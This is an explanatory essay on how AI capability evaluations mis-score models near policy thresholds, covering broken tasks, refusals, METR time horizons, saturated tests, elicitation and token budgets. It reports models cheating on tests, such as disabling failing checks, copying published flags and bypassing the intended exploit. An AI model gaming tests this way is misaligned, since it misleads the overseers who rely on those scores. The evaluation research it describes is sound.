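Some tests contain mistakes that make a model look less capable than it is, which can hide that it has crossed a threshold. A missing file may make a task impossible, a tool may fail, or a grader may reject a correct answer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 150 attempts that graders had marked as failures, which found this last error at a material rate.

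Refusals have the same effect when testers count them as inability. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts, the full logs of what a model wrote and did, from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, which involved finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. One model, which AISI calls B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. Over its 710 attempts, it called the tool for submitting flags 60,000 times, typically to submit a refusal.

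Other faults were less obvious. Three models gave up on some tasks after an initial attempt, for instance by claiming that the task was impossible or asking the user for help. When a model wrote a message without using a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue, and these exchanges used up some of its token budget. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode even though AISI had set it to high. None of these faults could be seen in the headline result, which was that the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

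AISI could not tell how many more tasks the models would have solved without these faults. Suppose a model succeeds in 35% of all its attempts and refuses another 30%. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 35%, if it would have failed every task it refused, to 65%, if it would have solved them all. Leaving out the refusals gives 50%, but this is right only if the refused tasks were as hard as the rest. Testers need to rerun the refused tasks with a model that will attempt them. But if the threshold concerns what the public can do with the finished product, the test should measure refusals too.

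### Faults that raise a score

Leaked answers can make a model appear to have crossed a threshold when it hasn't. Answers can leak into the training data, which is why Ku also used a law school test released after the models' training data ended. They can also leak during the test, through internet access or files left in the test environment. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre within NIST, once found that models had taken an answer from a configuration file. In a test based on old hacking competitions, CAISI caught GPT-5 finding published solutions online and submitting the flags.

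A model can also pass a test without doing the task. On a set of 498 software problems, CAISI found that o4-mini passed five with changes that clearly did not fix the fault, such as disabling the failing check. In a test that required models to take a server offline through a specific known flaw, GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data.

CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, and successful cheating on five of 498 problems adds only one percentage point to a score. But even a modest rate of cheating can affect whether a model passes when its score is near the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 45% has only a 2.5% chance of passing a test that requires it to solve 200 of 400 tasks. If leaked answers let it solve a tenth of the tasks it would otherwise fail, its expected score rises to 50.5% and its chance of passing to about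 60%.

Some benchmarks are much worse affected. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited 15 benchmarks and found that the share of attempts with a fault that could affect the score ranged from zero to 67%. In a typical fault, the model could find and copy an answer it was meant to work out. Five of the samples contained only attempts that already looked suspicious, so their rates don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

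Every recent model tested in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* still tried to cheat in some of its runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. However, its automated monitor may miss some attempts, and asking the models helps little, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

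When testers catch a model cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
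| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

A forecast that the model would reach 24 hours would be wrong under the first estimate and right under the other two. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can understate a model's ability because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and therefore its score.

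### Checking the transcripts

Most of these faults don't show in the final score, so testers have to read transcripts or have another model scan them. AISI paid only about £30 to scan 90 long transcripts for one type of statement. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends giving the scanning model the full instructions that the tested model received, because without them it can't determine whether a shortcut broke the rules.

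Reviewers can introduce bias through what they choose to check. If they check only failures, as in the audit of computer-use tests, they will find correct answers that the grader rejected but not wrong answers that it accepted, so every correction will raise the score. Checking only successes has the opposite effect. A developer that expects its model to stay below a threshold has a reason to examine a surprising pass more closely than a surprising fail. It is fairer to check samples of both, and to decide how to treat each kind of fault before anyone knows the verdict.

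### Which version of the model

A forecast may name a model that changes after the first test. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed one network, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete another, Cooling Tower. A newer checkpoint completed both, The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A forecast that Mythos Preview would be able to complete both networks would have looked wrong on the first checkpoint and right on the second, although the model's name was the same.

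The improvement on the two networks could partly be luck. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, two equally capable checkpoints would produce a split at least as uneven as three successes to none about one time in five by chance. AISI still described the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger, and warned that its estimates of what AI can do can change meaningfully with later iterations of a model.

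Even without further training, the same model can also vary between the companies that host it. They may allow different lengths of input, or store the model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory. The International Network warns that these differences can materially change what the model can do, and advises evaluators to record which company hosted the model as well as its version.

A forecaster therefore has to say which checkpoint counts. If only the released checkpoint counts, the forecast may miss a more capable version that the developer uses internally or finishes a month later. Counting any checkpoint avoids this, but then the forecast can't be declared wrong until the developer stops updating the model or a stated deadline passes.

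## Tests that run out of hard tasks: the case of time horizons

A test can distinguish two strong models only if it has tasks that at least one of them fails. When a model passes nearly every task, its score no longer shows how much more it could do. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 on MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so scores have little room to rise.

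METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task instead of a percentage, so it can be used to compare models whose horizons differ by a factor of thousands. It is probably the most widely cited measure of AI capability, and outsiders have checked it closely because METR publishes its data. But it also has a ceiling, and a model that nears the top of METR's test gets a high estimate with almost no upper limit on the error.

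### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person raises less than they would an ordinary average. The set METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, ranging in length from about a second to about 30 hours. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

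The model then attempts each task, usually six or eight times, and an automatic grader marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

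If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is only 71 minutes. With the same h and a steeper slope of β = 1, it would be three hours.

To get a 95% interval, METR draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from those it has, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again. It does this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may always solve some two-hour tasks and always fail others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR first put at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the same tasks therefore adds little information. The horizon is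 measured by how long tasks take people, not the model, and models are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete.

A time horizon also applies only to the kind of task tested. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use tasks than on software tasks, so a threshold of "a 24-hour time horizon" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task.

### Two models near the top of the test

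In late 2025, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in a January METR note that people should take those error bars literally. Kwa had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The test then had only 14 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (the January version of the test) raised this to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 became 5 hours 20 minutes, and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks.

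Changing the tasks changed the estimates for some other models more. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, mostly because of the new tasks and random noise. A forecast that GPT-5 would have a horizon of at least three hours would have been wrong in December and right by the end of January, although the model hadn't changed.

The intervals widened again with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the result from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (The 14.5-hour figure dates from before March, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow and inflated recent models' horizons.) In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its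 chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The interval is so wide because the curve is shallow. With β at 0.6, models with horizons of 5, 12 and 66 hours would succeed at a 16-hour task 33%, 46% and 70% of the time. A thirteenfold difference in the horizon therefore changes the success rate by only 37 percentage points. With 31 independent tasks of that length, the standard error would be about 9 points, so a 95% interval around 46% would run from roughly 28% to 63%. That covers most of the difference between the success rates of the 5-hour and 66-hour models. METR's real long tasks are even less informative because they vary in length and come in related groups.

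Tasks were also scarce at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that METR had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range that contained the leading models' horizons in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar material, even unintentionally.

### How much the analysis matters

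METR calculates its interval on the assumption that the curve has the right shape and the human times are correct. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested how the analyst's choices affect the time horizon of Opus 4.6.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
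| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

If a policy set its threshold at eight hours, or one working day, the model would have crossed it under the first two analyses but not under the other three. All five results fall within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, so they are consistent with the published estimate. But that interval is too wide to show whether the model has crossed an eight-hour threshold.

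In the second row, the model gets credit for more successes, yet its horizon falls. This happens because Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. A logistic curve steep enough to fit its results on long tasks would make such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve is shallower and falls to 50% at a longer task length. Some of the model's apparent ability at 12-hour tasks therefore came from its mistakes on tasks of a few minutes.

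The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from excluding a handful of public machine learning tasks. Opus 4.6 solved one of these every time, though Opus 4.5 had never solved it, and Opus 4.6 also did much better on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of optimization problem and that a few tasks now have a lot of influence on the result.

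Estimates of the 80% horizon are more contentious. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argued that METR's figures were about ten times too high. Tasks that take people the same time can vary greatly in difficulty for a model, and at a success rate of 80%, the unusually hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects this variation because they fit it to all the tasks of each length. Moss admitted misdescribing METR's method but did not accept that it was equivalent to explicitly averaging over the tasks.

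For one recent model, probably Opus 4.5, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes and Moss estimated about 5. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got results for recent AI models about twice as high as METR's. The statistician thought Moss's results probably differed because Moss had treated rough guesses of task length as measured times, which makes task difficulty look more erratic than it is. I find no sign that the exchange settled the disagreement, so whether the model crossed a threshold of 30 minutes at 80% reliability would depend on which estimate is used.

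This kind of test cannot measure horizons at still higher reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The method depends on tasks getting steadily harder for models as they get longer for people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student at the same time. In their version,

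log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where α is the model's ability and θ is the task's difficulty. They then let the data determine how θ depends on human time, using a spline, a flexible curve that in this case could level off but never fall.

Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans took, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. On all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried, the new curves also predicted results on unseen task families better than a version of METR's method.

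For the strongest models, which matter most for thresholds, the different curves nearly coincided, which is reassuring about METR's choice of curve within the range it has tested. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for tasks longer than 30 hours to follow the same pattern. If there were another flat stretch between, say, 40 and 200 hours, a slight improvement could move a model past every threshold in that range, and extrapolating from shorter tasks would not predict the jump.

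### Errors in the human times

Measures of how long a task takes people are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the noise, but most of the longest tasks have only an estimate.

Even errors that are random for each task can bias the result at the top of the range. Some of the tasks with the longest recorded times are there because the person was slow or the estimate was too high. A model that solves such a "20-hour" task may have done work that would normally take a person ten hours. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This produced the 36% reduction for Opus 4.6 in the table above, though METR could not rule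 out anything from no reduction to 60%.

A bias that affects all the human times together matters more than random error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, found that including the random uncertainty in human times widened the models' intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error could arise if the people METR hired were consistently slower or faster than the experts a threshold refers to.

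METR leaves out people who fail a task, because they often fail for irrelevant reasons, such as giving up. But a failed six-hour attempt is still some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. This correction raises the estimates, while METR's correction for noise lowers them. A model with an official horizon of 20 hours could therefore be on either side of a 24-hour threshold, depending on which correction an analyst considers more important.

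### The harder tasks of November 2026

METR replaced its ageing test with a broader one on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

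Longer tasks let a test measure longer time horizons, but they don't show whether a model can do work that nobody can grade automatically. METR therefore added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff did not find any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

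These results matter for a threshold such as Anthropic's on automated research, because researchers have to choose what to work on as well as write code. A model with a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks could still have poor research judgement, and its horizon would then make it look closer to the threshold than it is. Tests of judgement are also limited in what they can measure, because people must grade the answers and may disagree about what a good one is.

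### A steady trend and an uncertain crossing

Errors that make a single model's horizon very uncertain can leave the trend across models almost untouched. Suppose horizons grow exponentially:

H(T) = H₀ × 2^(T/D)

where T is the date and D is the doubling time. If every human time is too long by a factor c, every horizon is too long by the same factor. On a logarithmic chart the whole line moves up, but its slope, and therefore D, stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

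The wide range of the data also helps. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours, so the horizon doubled more than 14 times between them. If the estimate for one model is off by a factor of two, the error is equal to just one of those doublings.

If horizons double every D months and measurements are off by a factor of c, the date on which the trend line crosses a fixed threshold shifts by D × log₂(c) months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and an error factor of 2.3, the shift is 4.3 months in either direction. A forecast that horizons will pass 40 hours "in 2027" might well be judged the same way despite this error. The error matters much more for a forecast about a particular model. If it also applied to the new tasks, a model with a measured horizon of 27 hours could have a true horizon between 12 and 62 hours, and nobody could say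 whether it had passed 40.

The 5-to-66-hour interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the doubling time of 131 days that METR had estimated in January. Comparing two models on the same tasks is somewhat easier, because an unusually easy set of tasks tends to raise the estimates for both. A forecast that a new model will have twice the horizon of an old one is therefore a little easier to check than a forecast that it will reach 24 hours.

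The trend is also uncertain. When METR changed its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a bigger change than any that ErnestScribbler found by reanalysing the existing tasks. If METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others, and the slope would be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Even accurate measurements of the past would leave the forecast uncertain. Moss found that four different shapes of growth fitted the data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

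### Near-perfect scores on cyber tasks

AISI has the same difficulty with its time horizons for cyberattack skills, which it measures at 80% reliability. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted its cap on tokens. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

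In February, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But three months earlier AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

Six successes out of six leave the model's success rate uncertain, even on tasks of that length. If the six were a random sample of long cyber tasks, the exact 95% interval for the success rate would run from 54% to 100%. A model that solves 80% of such tasks would get all six about a quarter of the time. The upper end of the horizon estimate is even less certain, because there are no failures to show where the model's ability runs out. When a model passes every task in a test, a longer horizon always fits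 the results at least as well as a shorter one, and the fitted h has no finite value.

Suppose a threshold is set at a 100-hour horizon and two models have true horizons of 30 and 300 hours, with β equal to 1. On 8-hour tasks, they would succeed 79% and 97% of the time. The weaker model would have a 24% chance of solving six out of six, and the stronger one an 85% chance. The model above the threshold is therefore only about 3.5 times as likely to get a perfect score, even though its horizon is ten times as long. On six 100-hour tasks, the weaker model would have a 3% chance of solving at least four, and the stronger one an 83% chance.

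A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a low threshold. For example, a model that solves every task up to 12 hours long has crossed a threshold set at a one-hour horizon. But to show that a model is below a threshold, testers need tasks near that level that the model attempts properly and fails. Once the model stops failing such tasks, a developer that wants to rule out a crossing has to build harder ones or rely on other evidence.

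Harder tasks are slow and expensive to make. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks at over a million dollars. That works out to more than $300 an hour for 3,200 hours of work. At METR's minimum rate, the testers would still cost $160,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the leading public models will go from 27 hours to 160 in about nine months.

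## Elicitation effort and the size of the gap it leaves

Even with hard tasks, testers can reach the wrong verdict if they don't get the model's best work. A model that fails a 20-hour task may be unable to do it, or it may have run out of tokens two thirds of the way through. In the second case, someone with more money or a better scaffold might succeed with the same model.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the best score that someone could reach and the score that testers observed. Let r stand for the resources an actor has, including money, time, skill and tools, and let E(r) be the set of all the ways to use the model that those resources allow. If s(e) is the model's long-run score when someone uses it in way e, the gap is

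G(r) = max s(e) − s_obs, with e in E(r)

where s_obs is the observed score.

The gap between the score testers observe and the score an actor could get depends on the actor. Suppose testers observe a score of 42% and the threshold is 50%. A criminal group with $1,000 could reach 55%, a gap of 13 points, and a government laboratory could reach 70%, a gap of 28 points. Someone who only types requests into a chat window would get 35%, so for that person the gap is negative and the test overstated the danger. Whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on which of these actors the threshold is about.

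### What a failure shows

If a model completes a simulated attack without cheating, it can do so, however many other attempts failed. A failure shows only that this particular effort did not find the ability. How much it should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the effort was to find the ability if it was there. If that chance is d, and the probability that the model had the ability was p before the test, then after a failure the probability is

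p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose there is a 40% chance (p) that a model has the ability, and a team tests the model without finding it. If the team's effort was thorough enough to have a 90% chance (d) of finding the ability in a model that has it, the result lowers p to 6%. With d at 50%, p falls to 25%, and with d at 20%, only to 35%. In all three cases the team would report that the model did not reach the threshold. Nobody can measure d directly, and a developer that would rather not find the ability has a reason to keep d low.

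Readers can't judge the elicitation effort unless testers describe it, and academic papers often leave that description out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that evaluated language models. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% stated whether the reasoning mode was on. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that without a description of the elicitation, a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about one test configuration.

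### What each kind of effort adds

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Rewording a question barely changes a strong model's average score on multiple-choice tests, but on harder tasks, asking the model to try again can help a lot. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. After each submission, the model was told only that its answer had been saved, then invited to refine it or try something different. Average scores rose by 5 to 13 percentage points between the first submission and the best one, depending on the benchmark.

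Telling the model whether each answer was right increased the gain from resubmitting more on some tests than on others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, the gain rose from 9 points to 25. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it rose from 5 points to 7.5.

In these figures, a task counts as solved if any submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission from the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. As with retries, counting any right submission is appropriate for an attacker who can tell when an answer has worked.

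Starting again from scratch can also help. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the tokens raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised that chance by only 3 points on average, and the three newest models did worse. A tester would therefore underestimate those three models at mathematics by always splitting the budget, and most models on the exam by never splitting it.

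Better scaffolds have a less predictable effect. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard that runs 18 models in several scaffolds. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one built for the benchmark achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Most of the specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so by using far more tokens. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, the same switch helped some models and hurt others.

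Developers' own coding scaffolds don't always beat simple ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly ten points higher on SWE-bench Pro with Claude Code than with a standardised scaffold. But in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the same model's time horizon was higher with Claude Code than with METR's default scaffold in 50.7% of resamples of the data, about what chance would produce. GPT-5's time horizon was higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with the default in only 14.5% of resamples. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, and GPT-5 sometimes ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

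Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task. Removing a simple habit such as refusing may take very few examples, but teaching a model to do a long task well takes many more, and people have to write or grade them. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, warns that training a model to imitate people may even hold it back. On one set of AI research tasks, models checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so a model trained to work like a person could lose a strategy that suits it. Testers also use fine-tuning to expose abilities that a model conceals.

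A success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model the skill. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), this hardly matters, since an attacker could do the same training. If outsiders will only be able to use the model through a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning, the result may overstate what they can do with it.

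### AISI's study of token budgets

For a long time, testers could cap the number of tokens with little effect on results, because models tended to lose track of long tasks or fail to recover from mistakes. That changed for cyber tasks with the models of November 2025. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers typically allowed.

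AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, extended this work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. AISI gave models very large compute budgets and measured how their scores changed as the budget grew. It also tracked the models' reliability and efficiency, and the difficulty of the hardest tasks they solved.

A single long run supplies results for many budgets. If a model solves a task after 12 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at 10 million and a success at 15 million. For tasks that a model either solves or doesn't, the score at budget b is

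S(b) = (1/N) × (number of runs solved within b tokens)

where N is the total number of runs. AISI therefore describes capability as a curve. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower limit on what the model can do.

On AISI's cyber tasks, the curves rose steadily. About 8% of the tasks, or roughly six in a suite of 70 to 80, were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. These tasks would all have looked impossible under a smaller cap. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

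AISI found similar gains on two public software benchmarks, where raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a test of responses to medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget, so extra tokens didn't help. AISI thinks more computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

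Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI compared how long each task takes a person with the fewest tokens any model had needed for it, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work. A cap on tokens therefore acts much like a cap on task length, and it cuts off the tasks that matter most for a high threshold.

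McFadyen and colleagues, who also work mainly at AISI, measured how much testers would gain by going beyond the largest budgets in common use.

| Benchmark | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
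| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in software don't contradict AISI's 25%, because most of that improvement came at budgets that some testers already use. Other testers use under a million tokens on the same two benchmarks and would miss the improvement. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, so they treat all their results as a lower limit on what extra compute can achieve.

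### A threshold at eight hours

AISI also recalculated its time horizons for cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, with different token budgets. For the leading models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If a policy set its threshold at 8 hours, a tester using the smaller budget would find the leading models well below it, while one using the larger budget would find that they had crossed it. If the horizon grows smoothly as a power of the budget between those two points, it reaches 8 hours at about 21 million tokens.

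Neither figure is precise. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. The 2-hour figure is also surprising, because Claude Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the six longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. Failures on shorter tasks could have lowered the fitted curve.

How the curve is measured may also exaggerate the difference between budgets. In a review of ways to measure capability, METR notes that a model may work differently if it expects a different budget. Stopping a 50-million-token run after 2.5 million tokens can therefore give a lower score than telling the model from the start that it has only 2.5 million.

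AISI explained in May that it had kept the 2.5-million cap in its earlier horizon estimates so that models could be compared over time and their horizons stayed measurable. That is a sensible way to track progress, but it is a mistake to use the resulting number to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The token budget also affects forecasts. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so for models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons double every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, they double every 2.9 months with the larger one. A forecaster who starts from 2 hours and uses the slower trend would expect a 100-hour horizon in just over two years, while one who starts from 14 hours and uses the faster trend would expect it in about eight months.

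Cost is a weak reason to use a small token budget on tasks like these. In the March study, AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,000 per model. Much larger budgets get expensive, though, because each doubling adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate of 5.4 points per doubling, reaching 50% would take about 660 million tokens, or roughly $130 a run if the cost rises in proportion.

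### When elicitation does set an upper limit

According to Redwood Research's analysis, the failure of a red team (testers who play the part of attackers) can be good evidence that real attackers would fail too, provided the team has at least as much skill and labour as they do. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than all the lone terrorists likely to try. If researchers publish a better method during the test, the team can use it too.

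This works only while the model and the conditions of its use stay fixed. No developer can assemble a red team to match the entire machine learning research community, which may spend years improving the tools around a published model. Redwood Research also distinguishes the danger posed by human attackers from a harder problem. Something in real use may trigger dangerous behaviour that the test never did, and a skilled red team does not rule this out.

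The gap doesn't have to be zero for a "not crossed" verdict to be sound. It only has to be smaller than the distance to the threshold:

s_obs + G_max(r) < T

where T is the threshold and G_max(r) is the largest gap the testers consider plausible for that actor. If a model scores 30%, the threshold is 50% and testers are confident that attackers could add no more than 10 points, they can rule out a crossing. At 45% they can't. The difficult part is justifying the 10 points, and for a model whose score is still climbing with every doubling of the budget, it may be impossible.

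### How testers decide to stop

Testers can always try another prompt, so they need a rule for when to stop. One option is a standard protocol that fixes the amount of work in advance. In an example protocol, METR (2024) assumed a small team with a few million dollars, which is much less than it costs to train a leading model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a checklist that includes running a pilot study, fixing egregious failures and trying the known prompting techniques. A protocol makes models easier to compare and makes it harder for the developer to stop when the result is convenient. But it goes out of date, as the old token caps did.

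Testers can also keep improving their elicitation until only real failures are left. Guidelines from METR (2024) distinguish "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and are weak evidence of what the model can do, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. A failure caused by a broken tool is spurious. A model that repeatedly misunderstands the task may have a real limitation, or it may need a prompt that nobody has thought of. Which fixes are obvious also changes as people learn to use a model.

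A plateau check is a more mechanical method, in which testers raise the token budget until the score stops rising. METR did this for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. With 8 million tokens the curve had not clearly levelled off, so METR ran the model again with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed, and METR concluded that tokens were probably not the main constraint. On AISI's cyber tasks, a similar increase made a large difference, so testers can't assume that a plateau on one kind of task will also appear on another.

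McFadyen and colleagues put a number on it. They calculated

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

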